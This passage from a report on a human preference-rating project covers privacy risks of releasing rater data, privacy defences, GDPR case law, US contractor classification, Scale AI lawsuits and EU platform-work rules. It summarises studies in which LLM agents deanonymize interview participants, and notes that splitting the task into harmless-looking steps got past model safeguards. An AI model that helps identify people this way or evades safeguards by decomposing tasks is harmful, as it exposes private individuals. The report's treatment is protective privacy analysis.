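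A larger cell can also reveal a rater's answer if everyone in it gave the same one. Suppose all 12 Germans over 50 in a dataset preferred the same answer to a question about abortion. Anyone who knows that a neighbor is in that group can then learn the neighbor's choice without finding the neighbor's row.

### Unique in the file, common in the country

A rater whose traits are unique in a dataset may share them with thousands of people outside it. Suppose Juniper's file has only one nurse over 50 from Vermont, where 3,000 nurses are over 50. A stranger who picks one of them at random has a 1 in 3,000 chance of identifying the rater. But if the rater lists Quillwork on her LinkedIn profile, the stranger can narrow the search to Juniper's 150 doctors and nurses, and she is the only match. The risk therefore depends on whether outsiders can find out who took part.

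Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, give formulas for the case where they can't. Let n be the size of the population and p the probability that a random member has the traits in question. For someone with those traits:

chance of being unique = (1 − p)^(n − 1)

chance that a match is correct = (1 − (1 − p)^n) / (np)

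The second number is higher because a guess between two or three lookalikes is sometimes right.

Rocher and colleagues applied this to a case from the 1990s. Latanya Sweeney had used the zip code, birth date and gender of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, to find his medical records in hospital data that didn't include names. Weld had a 58% chance of being the only person with that combination, so Sweeney's match had a 77% chance of being right. If the data had also included his number of children (five), the match would have had a 99.8% chance of being right.

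Rocher and colleagues' best-known estimate is that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people unique. The abstract applies this figure to Americans, but the analysis covers only Massachusetts. The figure also assumes far more detail than Juniper records about anyone, so it shows the risk of long questionnaires but doesn't estimate the risk for a file with three coarse fields.

Identification gets harder as the pool of candidates grows. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives an example of a method that correctly identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000. The paper's model predicts only 21% in a pool of 10,000. When tested on pools ten times larger than those measured, the model's forecasts were typically off by about five percentage points. A trial on Juniper's 1,500 raters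 would therefore show how well a colleague could identify a rater, but would exaggerate how well a stranger searching a whole country could.

Even without a census, a lab can estimate how likely a stranger is to identify a rater. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* (2022) describes how to build an artificial population from the dataset, draw a sample from that population, and calculate how often a record in the sample is matched to the right person.

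### The pattern of ratings

In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed how little someone would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. The algorithm scores every record by how well it fits a few known ratings, giving more weight to rarely rated films. It accepts the best match only if its score is much higher than the second-best score.

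The algorithm could single out 99% of records using eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates accurate to within two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough to single out 68%. Dates helped a lot, but even without them, the algorithm could single out 84% of subscribers given six of eight films outside the 500 most popular.

Netflix had argued that publishing records for only a sample of its subscribers would protect them. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this by deleting a person's record and running the search again. The algorithm usually reported correctly that the record wasn't there, so a match was good evidence that it had found the right person.

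Their test with real outside information was much smaller. They compared the Netflix data with the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film site IMDb and found two of those users in the Netflix data. Both matches were extremely strong, and one exposed ratings that hinted at the person's politics and religion. The experiment shows that records are distinctive, but not how many people have left enough clues in public to be found.

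Juniper's raters leave distinctive records too, because each judges only 800 of the 400,000 pairs and only three people see any one pair. Suppose a rater complains online about a silly question on carpet stains, and a week later about one on rental deposits. Two other people judged the carpet pair. If Quillwork assigns pairs at random, the chance that at least one of them also judged the deposit pair is about 2 × 2/1,499, or 0.3%. So if the published file has rater codes, the two posts will almost always match only one rater's record, even if the rater never said which answers they chose.

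The 40 pairs that everyone judges avoid this problem, but a rater's choices on them can still identify the rater. If opinion on each pair is evenly split and the choices are independent, 15 choices can form 32,768 patterns, far more than the 1,500 raters. Someone who knew 15 of a rater's choices could therefore usually find that rater's other choices.

Dropping the pairs that two releases share may not prevent someone from linking raters across them. The review *Anonymization* (2024) describes profiling attacks, which match people by habits that persist over time. A rater who nearly always picks the shorter answer and works at three in the morning could plausibly be recognized in both releases.

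### The wording of explanations

Language models with web search have made it easy to identify people from their writing. The closest real example to raters' explanations is a set of 1,250 interviews about AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, which Anthropic published in December 2025 after redacting some details.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used one model to pick out the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work. A second model searched the web for the publications and rated its confidence in each match. Li checked the results by hand and concluded that the second model had found the right publication for six of the 24. Some were dissertations, which have only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Breaking the job into harmless-looking steps got around the models' safeguards.

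Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 of the scientists. Their AI agent named 11, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. They couldn't be certain because they didn't have the true names.

Lermen and colleagues tested the agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose identities were known because they had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, the agent named 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, for $1 to $4 per person. People who link their accounts are probably much easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous, as the researchers acknowledge.

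*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews, repeated promising searches, and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. This left matches for 43 people, or 3.4%, which again could not be checked against true names. At the same rate, 51 of Juniper's raters would be matched.

Juniper's explanations are less personal than the interviews, but there are far more of them. Wen and Li's artificial interviews, modeled on Anthropic's, each contain about 800 words of answers. A Juniper rater who wrote 800 explanations of 15 words each would produce 12,000 words. One explanation may mention a hospital night shift, another a childhood in Mombasa, and another a daughter with diabetes. The rater code makes it possible to combine these details into a description of one person.

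Li notes that some of the scientists doubted their own technical skills, criticized colleagues or described using AI in ways that might break their employer's rules. Li asked Anthropic to take the interviews down at least temporarily and ask the participants to consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the public release of raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the script for the general workforce interviews included an assurance that people's answers "won't be personally attributed" to them, which someone could easily read as a promise of anonymity.

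Wen and Li also tested ways of editing text to protect people. They based their 822 artificial interviews on real people who had answered questions publicly on Reddit, so they knew the right names. They tried 12 combinations of models and settings on 143 of the interviews.

| Treatment of the text | Average share of people identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask names, places and similar details | 62.0% |
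| Mask, then paraphrase | 45.9% |
| Remove passages that a trained model marked as risky | 35.1% |
| Replace identifying details with false ones | 34.2% |

At least one model had already solved each of the 143 interviews, so the 75.1% is not a general rate. The comparison between rows is more informative. After masking, the standard treatment, 85.3% of the people were still identified by at least one of the 12 combinations. Adding false details worked better on average, though some models disregarded them as transcription errors. False details also make the text less useful for research.

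Professors were the easiest group to identify and actors the hardest, probably because professors' research and employers are easy to look up. Juniper's American doctors and lawyers may face a similar risk. Models can also pick the wrong person. When a search turned up the right name but the model chose someone else, it usually named a specific real person, who could be blamed for opinions they never expressed.

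### What a trained preference model can leak

Larkfield might publish its reward model and keep the judgments private. A plain reward model has no input for the rater, so no one can use it to look up what R-0417 chose. But someone may be able to tell that a particular pair of answers was in the training data, because models tend to fit their training examples better than new ones. In a membership inference attack, the attacker measures the gap between the model's scores for the two answers, compares it with the gaps for similar pairs, and treats an unusually large gap as a sign that the model was trained on the pair.

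The attacker then learns roughly which answer the raters preferred, but not who they were. This matters most if the attacker already knows who judged the pair, or if the question came from a real user's private chat.

The risk also depends on how the lab trains the chatbot. Direct preference optimization trains it on the compared answers themselves, while the usual method uses a separate reward model. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) found that direct preference optimization makes membership inference easier. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) found a similar difference in how often models repeat their training examples. The usual method exposes the raters' data less directly because the chatbot learns only from the reward model's scores.

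A personalized reward model leaks much more. It stores a set of numbers for each rater, so anyone who has the model can predict R-0417's preference on a question R-0417 never saw. They could then compare the predictions with the public opinions of someone they suspect is R-0417. The lab should protect such a model as carefully as the rater-level data. If the lab trains a model to write explanations, it should also check whether the model repeats raters' sentences.

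### Simple defenses and their costs

A lab can give raters fresh random codes for each release, so nobody can join two files by code. This takes almost no effort, but it fails if both files contain some of the same judgments, since two pairs are usually enough to reconnect a Juniper rater's records.

Removing the codes altogether is safer. Someone who knows that a rater judged the carpet pair will then find three choices that aren't linked to choices on any other pair. If all three people chose B, that still reveals the rater's choice, but not the rest of their record. Without the codes, however, outside researchers can't tell whether the same people repeatedly disagree with the majority, and they can't remove a careless rater's work.

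Broader categories protect people in small cells. If Juniper merged its two older age bands, the smallest of the remaining eight cells would have 31 people, but nobody could study how raters over 50 differ from the rest. The lab also has to check that readers can't work out a hidden count by subtraction. If the report omits the number of Kenyans over 50 but gives the counts for the other two age bands and the total of 600, readers can calculate the missing number.

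Withholding the written explanations removes the riskiest part of the file, but also the best evidence of why raters disagree. Larkfield could instead have its staff sort the explanations into categories such as "more accurate" and "kinder", and publish only the categories.

With controlled access, researchers apply to use the data, promise not to identify anyone and analyze it on the lab's server, which releases only results that staff have checked. Wen and Li are taking a similar approach by withholding their artificial interviews and designing a hosted service for researchers. Controlled access takes staff time and slows research. It also lets a lab turn away its critics, so an independent committee should decide who gets access.

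### Differential privacy and randomized response

The simple defenses depend on guessing what an attacker knows. Differential privacy avoids the guess by adding measured randomness. It limits how much any one judgment can affect what other people see, whatever they already know. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the limit. For any two datasets that differ in one judgment, and any set of possible results S:

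P(result in S from one dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S from the other)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1, changing one judgment can make a result at most 2.72 times as likely.

Randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects, is one way to meet this standard. Before a rater's choice leaves their computer, the software keeps it with probability p and otherwise switches it to the other answer. An attacker who sees "B" knows that this was p / (1 − p) times as likely if the rater chose B as it was if they chose A. Setting that ratio equal to e^ε gives:

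p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1, the software keeps the true answer 73% of the time, so a rater whose record shows B can plausibly say they chose A.

Nobody can recover an individual's choice with certainty, but the lab can correct the total. Let t be the true share of raters who prefer B and q the share in the recorded data:

q = pt + (1 − p)(1 − t)

Solving for t gives:

t = (q − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

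If 60% of the recorded choices are B, the estimate is (0.60 − 0.27) / 0.46, or about 72%. The random switching had pulled the recorded share toward 50%.

The correction also magnifies chance errors, because it divides them by 0.46. If opinion is evenly split, the lab needs 1 / 0.46², or about 4.7, times as many judgments to get the same precision as before. If the true share is 72%, it needs about 5.5 times as many. Even at 4.7 times, Juniper would have to buy about 5.6 million judgments instead of 1.2 million.

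Randomized response protects only one judgment at a time. Under the simplest accounting, the epsilons add up, so a rater who makes 800 choices at ε = 1 has a total of 800, which provides almost no privacy guarantee for the whole record. To reduce the total to 1, the software would have to keep each answer only 50.03% of the time, and the lab would need about 2.6 million times as many judgments as it would without randomization. Randomized response is therefore better suited to one or two sensitive questions than to a training set.

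If raters trust the lab with their true choices, the lab can add noise only to the totals it publishes. Suppose it reports how many of 125 raters preferred B on one pair. At ε = 1, the standard method adds noise of about 1.4 raters, or 1.1 percentage points. This is much smaller than the sampling error of about 4.5 points, which randomized response would raise to almost 10. But the lab has to add more noise as it publishes more totals, and the original choices stay on its servers, where someone could steal them.

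### When coded data are still personal data

Whether the GDPR covers Larkfield's coded copy of the data depends largely on *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU Court of Justice decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which did not have the list linking codes to people. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them it would share comments with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed, and the SRB challenged that decision in court.

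The Court held that an opinion is so closely linked to the person who expresses it that it necessarily relates to them. A rater's written explanation is clearly an opinion, and a click on the better answer probably is too.

But data can relate to a person whom the holder has no way of identifying. The Court held that coded data aren't always personal for everyone who holds them. They are personal for a recipient who has means reasonably likely to identify the people, such as cross-checking the data with other sources. The SRB's duty to tell people about Deloitte didn't depend on whether Deloitte could identify them, because the SRB itself could identify everyone. The case applied the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data as the GDPR does. The Court sent the case back to a lower court to finish.

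Larkfield's copy is probably personal data if any of these is true:

- The contract lets Larkfield ask for a rater's name, for example to investigate fraud.
- The file contains very small groups, such as the two Kenyans over 50.
- It contains explanations that a language model could use to find the writer.

Under the GDPR, whether a means of identifying someone is reasonably likely to be used depends on its cost, the time it takes and the available technology. If identification takes a few minutes and costs a few dollars, as in the recent experiments, a lab can hardly dismiss it as unrealistic. A file that counted as anonymous in 2020 may therefore no longer qualify.

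Publishing the data makes the argument even harder to make. According to the Court, if third parties could reasonably identify people in data that a recipient passes on, the data are personal for that transfer and for what the third parties then do with them. Larkfield's case is strongest for its training copy, provided that copy contains only questions, answers and choices, without codes, traits or explanations.

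### A release checklist

Someone outside the project team should go through this list and have the power to stop the release.

1. **Permission.** Leave out everyone who refused publication or withdrew during the 60-day wait. Check that the notice covers each field, since permission to publish choices doesn't cover publishing age or gender with them.
2. **Codes and order.** Delete platform IDs, vendor codes and exact times, and shuffle the rows so that their order doesn't reveal who worked when.
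3. **Likely attackers.** Write down what a stranger, a colleague and a former supervisor would each know about a rater.
4. **Small groups.** Count the people in every combination of traits, including profession. Merge any group smaller than 20, then check whether readers could recover the hidden numbers by subtraction.
5. **Unanimous groups.** Look for groups whose members all made the same choice on a sensitive question.
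6. **Patterns.** Take two to 15 judgments from a rater's record, pretend to know nothing else, and count how many records fit. Repeat this for a few hundred raters.
7. **Text.** If the release includes any writing by raters, have a language model with web search try to identify volunteers who agreed to the test. Don't run it on everyone, because the searches themselves send raters' words to other companies.
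8. **Earlier releases.** Try to join the new file to everything the lab has already published.
9. **Future tests.** Repeat the tests every year with current models, and agree in advance who can take the file down if it fails.

The minimum of 20 is a judgment call, and a lab should set it higher if exposure could put raters in physical danger. For Juniper, the list leads to this plan:

| Data | Release |
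|---|---|
| Choices of raters who agreed to publication | Public, without rater codes or times |
| The same choices with fresh rater codes | Controlled access |
| Comparisons by age band, gender and first language | Public totals for groups of at least 20 |
| Written explanations | No release |
| Time per task and screenshots | No release |

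## Setting employment status and pay

Quillwork treats 900 of Juniper's 1,500 raters as independent contractors, including all 250 in the United States. Their contracts include this classification, but a contract can't settle a worker's legal status. If the American raters were legally employees, Quillwork would have to pay them at least the minimum wage for their working time and, in many cases, overtime, and cover part of their payroll taxes. The United States has no single test for employment status, so a rater in Los Angeles could be an employee under California law and a contractor under federal law for the same work.

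### California's ABC test

California presumes that a worker is an employee. To overcome the presumption, the company must prove all three parts of the ABC test:

- **A:** The worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
- **B:** The work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- **C:** The worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

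A rater in Fresno might compare chatbot answers at home and choose her own hours, while the platform decides which tasks she sees, allows 20 minutes for each, sets the price and rejects answers that don't follow its guidelines.

The rater's freedom to choose her hours helps the platform on part A, but probably not enough. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *ABC Test* cites a case about people who knitted clothes at home from a company's patterns. The court reasoned that knitting a sweater at midnight instead of in a factory during the day didn't reduce the company's control over how it was made. Rating guidelines work much like those patterns. A platform would have a better argument that it doesn't control an expert who designs her own test questions and works without a timer.

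Part B is the hardest for a vendor to satisfy. A shop that calls a plumber to fix a leak passes, because the shop doesn't sell plumbing, but a bakery that regularly hires cake decorators fails. A vendor that sells ratings and hires raters is more like the bakery. A lab that hired raters directly could argue that it sells chatbots, not ratings, but the argument would be weak if its own employees did similar work.

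For part C, the rater's business must exist when she does the work. Evidence might include a company registration, a license, or advertising to several customers. Making her sign a contract that calls her an independent contractor doesn't count.

A worker who fails any one part is an employee. A lawyer with her own practice might satisfy part C and still be an employee because she fails part B.

One exception to the ABC test covers contracts between two businesses, but only if the hiring company meets 12 criteria, according to the California Employment Development Department. One criterion is that the contractor can negotiate her own rates, so most platforms with fixed prices don't qualify. Another exception covers licensed lawyers who are practicing law, for whom California uses an older and more flexible test. Comparing two chatbot answers about a rent deposit is probably not practicing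 law, but a vendor could argue that it is.

### The federal test

The Fair Labor Standards Act sets the federal minimum wage and overtime rules. Courts applying it look at "economic reality", meaning whether a worker depends economically on the company or is in business for herself.

The official guidance on that question is about to change. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026) announces a final rule, dated November 19, that replaces one from 2024. The new rule takes effect on January 22, 2027, according to WisBusiness' *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the law firm Michael Best. The department had already told its investigators, in guidance from May 1, 2025, not to apply the 2024 rule. Courts can disagree with the department's reading of the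 law.

The 2024 rule gave no factor a fixed weight. The new rule emphasizes the company's control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss. Skill, the permanence of the relationship and whether the work is part of an integrated unit of production usually count for less.

For the rater in Fresno, the evidence on control is mixed. She sets her schedule and can work for rival platforms, but she can't change the time limit or the price. Her opportunity for profit looks more like an employee's. Contractors can earn more by investing in equipment or hiring helpers, while employees can generally do so only by working longer or faster, according to WisBusiness. She can't hire a helper, because the platform's rules bar anyone else from using her account. So she has a reasonable claim to employee status even under the looser test, though the result is much harder to predict than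 under California law.

Having another source of income doesn't make a rater independent. When the U.S. Department of Labor first proposed the rule, it said in *US Department of Labor proposes rule clarifying employee, independent contractor status* that actual practice matters more than what a contract allows in theory. A right to refuse tasks therefore does little to help a vendor argue that raters are independent if the platform stops offering work to people who use it.

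The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) welcomed the final rule, arguing that clarity helps companies hire contractors with confidence and sole proprietors stay in business. But the rule does not override state law, so a vendor that recruits nationally still has to pass the ABC test in California. Michael Best's lawyers expect federal rules to keep reversing as administrations change.

### What raters want from contractor status

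Outlier, Scale AI's platform, advertises "a flexible, low-commitment option for earning additional income". Its terms don't guarantee work, and raters do only the tasks they accept, when they choose and on their own equipment. A Scale AI spokesperson told Gazetteer SF that feedback from its contributors was "overwhelmingly positive" (*Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*).

Many raters value the flexibility. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, reporters contacted over 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed more than 50 in depth. Data work particularly attracted single mothers and women caring for elderly relatives. Mira Wallis, a researcher in Berlin, remembered a woman who listed the difficulties of platform work and then said that at least she knew she was free. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the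 Communications Workers of America union with the campaign group TechEquity, also says that American data workers value flexible and accessible work.

However, none of the workers AlgorithmWatch interviewed saw the job as a career opportunity. Freedom to choose your hours is also of little use if work is available only in the middle of the night. One interviewee in Portugal sometimes got an email at about 1 a.m. saying that tasks were available, and by morning they were gone.

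We can't tell from these interviews how many raters would turn down employment if they could still choose when to work. Employment might allow that, because an employer can let employees set their own hours. The main drawback of employment is probably that fewer people could get the work. A vendor that had to pay for training and waiting time would keep fewer raters, and someone who wants two hours of work a week might not get any. That matters to a student who wants occasional extra money, but someone who rates for 29 hours a week has much more to gain from a guaranteed wage.

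CalChamber's *independent contractor* advises California employers that a worker's preference to be a contractor does not legally make them one.

### The suits against Scale AI

In the first of the recent labor suits, workers sued Scale AI, Outlier and the staffing firm HireArt in federal court in October 2024, alleging that the companies had laid off more than 500 people without the required 60 days' notice.

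The main case on employment status, *McKinney v. Scale AI*, began in San Francisco on December 10, 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024). Steve McKinney, a former rater, alleged that Scale AI promised him $25 an hour but paid only part of it. He said the company cut or refused pay when tasks ran past its time limits and did not pay for mandatory training. He sought to represent an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 California workers, with potential damages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification*.

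Two more suits followed in January 2025. In one, an annotator from San Diego claimed unpaid overtime and money for missed rest periods. The other concerned psychological harm, which a later section covers.

On May 9, 2025, Chloe Agape filed another proposed class action against Scale AI and HireArt. She had started as a contractor in November 2023, become an hourly employee in March 2024 and moved to a salary that June, doing similar work throughout. Agape alleged that the company's time-tracking software missed meetings and phone calls, that she got no meal or rest breaks, and that the company discouraged her from recording overtime. If she is right, becoming an employee gave her a claim to better pay, but the company still did not record her hours accurately.

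On the same day, the Department of Labor dropped an investigation into possible Fair Labor Standards Act violations by Scale AI, HireArt and the freelancing company Upwork. The investigation had been open since at least August 2024. Gazetteer SF connected the decision to the Trump administration's looser enforcement on contract work. Dropping an investigation doesn't establish that a company followed the law, and it doesn't stop workers from suing.

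Scale AI later agreed to settle McKinney's case for $12.5 million while denying liability. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees, reports that the San Francisco court has given preliminary approval. The settlement covers people who worked as contributors for Scale AI or Smart Ecosystem, or through HireArt, while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. Class members can normally object or opt out before the judge decides on final approval.

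If the class has 10,000 to 20,000 members, as McKinney's complaint estimated, the average share is $625 to $1,250 before legal fees. Fees of one third, which are common in California class actions, would reduce that to between $417 and $833. The class may be larger than the estimate, because people kept joining the platform for more than a year after he sued.

### What the settlement leaves open

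No court has decided whether Scale AI's raters were employees. The law firm King & Siegel argues that the company settled because it would have struggled to prove parts A and B of the ABC test. That is plausible, since both parts look difficult for any rating platform to prove. But the firm makes its money from misclassification claims, and companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial.

The settlement doesn't bind other vendors or cover Scale AI's raters in other states. It also doesn't settle the status of a Californian who joined Outlier in March 2026. A former rater brought a similar misclassification suit in May 2025 against Surge AI, the company behind the platform DataAnnotation, and the court there can't treat Scale AI's payment as proof of anything. (The suits over Mercor's data breach concern privacy, not employment status.)

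Some settlements change workers' employment status. In October 2026, the city of San Francisco settled its suit against a gig staffing company for $2.3 million and a promise that everyone who works for the company in California will have employee status, according to Law360's *Staffing App Will Pay $2.3M, Treat Drivers As Employees*. For a rater who still works on a platform, employee status could be worth more than a check for a few hundred dollars.

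The Scale AI fund is also small by the standards of the gig economy. In the same month, Lyft agreed to pay $272 million over wages and benefits that drivers lost from 2016 to 2020 (Sumagaysay, 2026, *Lyft to pay $272 million in record-breaking settlement over drivers' compensation*). The claims end in 2020 because California voters approved a special status for app-based drivers that year. Raters have no such status, so their claims can keep growing.

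### What American raters earn

The best-known figures on American raters' pay come from the report by the Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, which combines a survey of 160 data workers with 15 in-depth interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours. The report multiplies these to get $22,620 a year:

$15 × 29 × 52 = $22,620

That figure is a useful illustration, but it is not the median income of the people surveyed, because the person with the median wage may not work the median hours. It also assumes 52 weeks of work.

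About two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight hours. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. A worker who earns the median wage for the median hours and waits another eight hours unpaid makes $435 in 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour.

A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mostly for food and medical care, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer. At least some of these people are therefore already employees, mostly of companies that supply workers to larger technology firms, yet their pay is low.

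A union can most easily reach its own members and their colleagues, and people with complaints may be more likely to answer. The survey's 160 responses are good evidence that low pay and unpaid waiting exist in the United States, but weaker evidence of how common they are.

AlgorithmWatch's interviews also suggest that unpaid work lowers raters' hourly earnings. John, a rater in Brighton, earned $15 an hour for 36 hours of paid work and nothing for 12 hours of training, an average of $11.25 an hour. Counting unpaid work, Outlier raters said they earned about $4 an hour in Portugal, under $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. These are the raters' own estimates, and nobody checked them against time records. AlgorithmWatch also cites a 2022 study of platform workers in lower-income countries who worked an average of 22.7 hours a week, about 34% of it unpaid.

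The advertised $170 an hour for condensed matter physicists is more than 11 times the survey's median, though experts can also lose hours to unpaid work.

### Working out effective hourly pay

Effective hourly pay is what a rater earns divided by all the time the job takes:

effective pay = hourly rate × paid hours / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

Suppose a platform advertises $25 an hour. A rater does six hours of paid tasks, an hour of training and an hour and a half of waiting:

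$25 × 6 / 8.5 = $17.65

Rejected work reduces effective hourly pay further, because workers are not paid for the time they spent on it. Some Outlier workers said they could earn nothing for a task if time ran out. One American teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document, could not find the last error the system had flagged, and faced losing the whole payment.

| The rater's day | Pay | Hours | Pay per hour |
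|---|---|---|---|
| Paid tasks only | $150 | 6 | $25.00 |
| With training and waiting | $150 | 8.5 | $17.65 |
| Platform also rejects 10% of the work | $135 | 8.5 | $15.88 |
| Rater also spends half an hour disputing the rejections | $135 | 9 | $15.00 |

In December 2026, the federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, California's is $16.90 and New York City's is $17.00. San Francisco's has been above $19 since July 2025. A rate of $17.65 is far above the federal minimum and a little above California's, but below San Francisco's. If the platform rejects more than about 4% of the work, the rater's pay falls below the California minimum.

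Comparing average pay with the minimum wage can make an employer look more law-abiding than it is. Federal law generally lets an employer average pay over the week, but California requires at least the minimum wage for each hour worked. If the rater were an employee there, and all 2.5 unpaid hours counted as work, she would be owed another $42.25 for the day even though her average was above the minimum. An average share of the Scale AI settlement, $625, would cover about 15 such days.

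Mandatory training normally counts as work. Waiting time is harder to classify. A rater who has to stay at her screen and accept a task within a minute is probably working, while one who gets an email and can answer it after dinner probably isn't. An employer also has to pay for hours spent on bad work, though it can retrain or dismiss a careless employee.

Taxes make the comparison worse for contractors. American employees and employers each pay 7.65% of wages toward Social Security and Medicare, while a contractor pays both halves, about 14.1% of earnings. After these taxes, a contractor with effective pay of $17.65 keeps about $15.16, less than the $15.61 an employee on California's minimum wage keeps.

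### Minimum wage and living wage

A minimum wage is the lowest pay the law allows, while a living wage is an estimate of what someone needs to earn to cover basic costs such as rent, food, transport and health care in a particular place. The estimate usually assumes full-time work and depends on how many people the worker supports. Governments generally don't enforce living wages, so a company that promises one should say whose estimate it uses. In 2023 Scale AI told *Forbes* that it was committed to paying a living wage.

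An hourly rate alone can't guarantee a living income, because raters often can't get full-time work. Suppose the living wage in a city is $25 an hour for 40 hours a week. A rater who gets only 29 paid hours needs $34.48 an hour to earn the same amount. The survey's figure of $22,620 a year was slightly above the 2025 federal poverty guideline for two people, $21,150, but well below the $26,650 for three.

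Effective hourly pay should meet the local living wage even if the project can't offer full-time work. Many raters, as vendors reasonably point out, want extra income and don't expect the job to cover their rent. But the vendor rarely knows which raters those are, and all raters spend the same unpaid hour on training. A vendor that recruits people by describing the job as a main source of income should also guarantee hours.

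### Status and pay for Juniper

Quillwork should hire any raters who live in California as employees. It sells ratings, so it would probably fail part B of California's ABC test however much freedom it gave them, and willful misclassification there can carry civil penalties of $5,000 to $25,000 per violation. It can hire them part-time and still let them choose their hours. Rejecting every applicant from California would also remove the legal risk, but it would deny those people the work.

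Elsewhere in the United States, Quillwork has a better case for contractor status if its doctors and lawyers can, in practice, negotiate their rates, turn down batches without losing future work and work without a timer. It should pay their normal hourly rate for onboarding and meetings. A nurse on $60 an hour who does 80 hours of comparisons and six hours of unpaid onboarding earns $55.81 an hour overall, which is still good pay but less than Quillwork offered her.

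Quillwork pays its raters in Germany and the Philippines per accepted task, so it has to convert an hourly target into a price per task. Germany's minimum wage, €13.90 an hour in 2026, doesn't cover genuine contractors, though the EU's new presumption of employment may change some raters' status. If the median comparison takes six minutes, €1.39 per comparison matches the minimum wage at that speed, but raters who typically take longer would earn less. If three-quarters of raters average eight minutes or less, they would earn at least the minimum at €1.86 per comparison. For 250 people making 800 comparisons each, the higher price adds €94,000 to a bill of €278,000.

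A cheaper option is to keep the price at €1.39 and top up the pay of anyone who earns less than the target. Quillwork would need no extra monitoring for this because it already records total time on the task page. It would have to add time spent on training and required waiting to that total. It would also have to check unusually slow batches before refusing a top-up, since a rater may have stopped to think about a question on suicide.

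Quillwork should also pay for honest work that Larkfield decides not to use. Juniper collects three judgments on each pair because people disagree, so a rater who disagrees with the other two hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Quillwork should withhold pay only when it has evidence of cheating, such as random clicking on the control questions, and only after the rater has had a chance to respond to that evidence.

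## Applying the new laws on platform and outsourced work

By December 2, 2026, every EU member state was supposed to have a law making it easier for people who work through digital platforms to show that they are employees. The law could affect Quillwork, which pays 250 Juniper raters in Germany per accepted task and treats them as contractors. The other 1,250 raters work outside the EU and depend on national labor law, though a global treaty adopted in June 2026 may one day protect them too.

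### Which vendors are platforms

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, defines a digital labor platform as one that provides a service at least partly online, does so at a customer's request, relies on individuals' paid work as an essential part of the service, and uses software to monitor those individuals or help make decisions about them. An Outlier-type platform meets all four criteria. The directive's preamble also mentions crowdwork platforms.

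Under the directive, a job board that only displays vacancies is not a platform, because it doesn't organize the work. A chatbot whose users press thumbs-up for free isn't one either. An outsourcing firm with an office in Lisbon might qualify if its software assigns and times tasks, because the definition doesn't require workers to be freelancers or to work at home. The firm's staff are already employees, but they would then gain the directive's protections against automated management.

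The directive covers work performed in the EU, wherever the platform is based and whatever law the contract names. It also covers people who work through an intermediary, such as a staffing firm. Member states must give them the same protection as people who contract with the platform directly, including by making both the platform and the intermediary liable where appropriate.

That liability doesn't extend to the platform's customer. Larkfield buys ratings from Quillwork, so the rule on intermediaries wouldn't make Larkfield pay wages that Quillwork owes. A lab that runs its own rating site could itself count as the platform.

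The Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, has proposed going further by making food delivery platforms employ their workers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), who discuss the proposal in *Employees without Employers*, think a ban on subcontracted labor would help. A similar rule for rating work would end arrangements in which raters have to work out which of three companies employs them.

### The presumption of employment

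Under Article 5, a rater points to facts that indicate direction and control, such as a timer, compulsory guidelines or penalties for refusing tasks. The law then presumes an employment relationship, and the platform has to prove otherwise. California's test is more generous to workers because it presumes employment without requiring them to show anything first.

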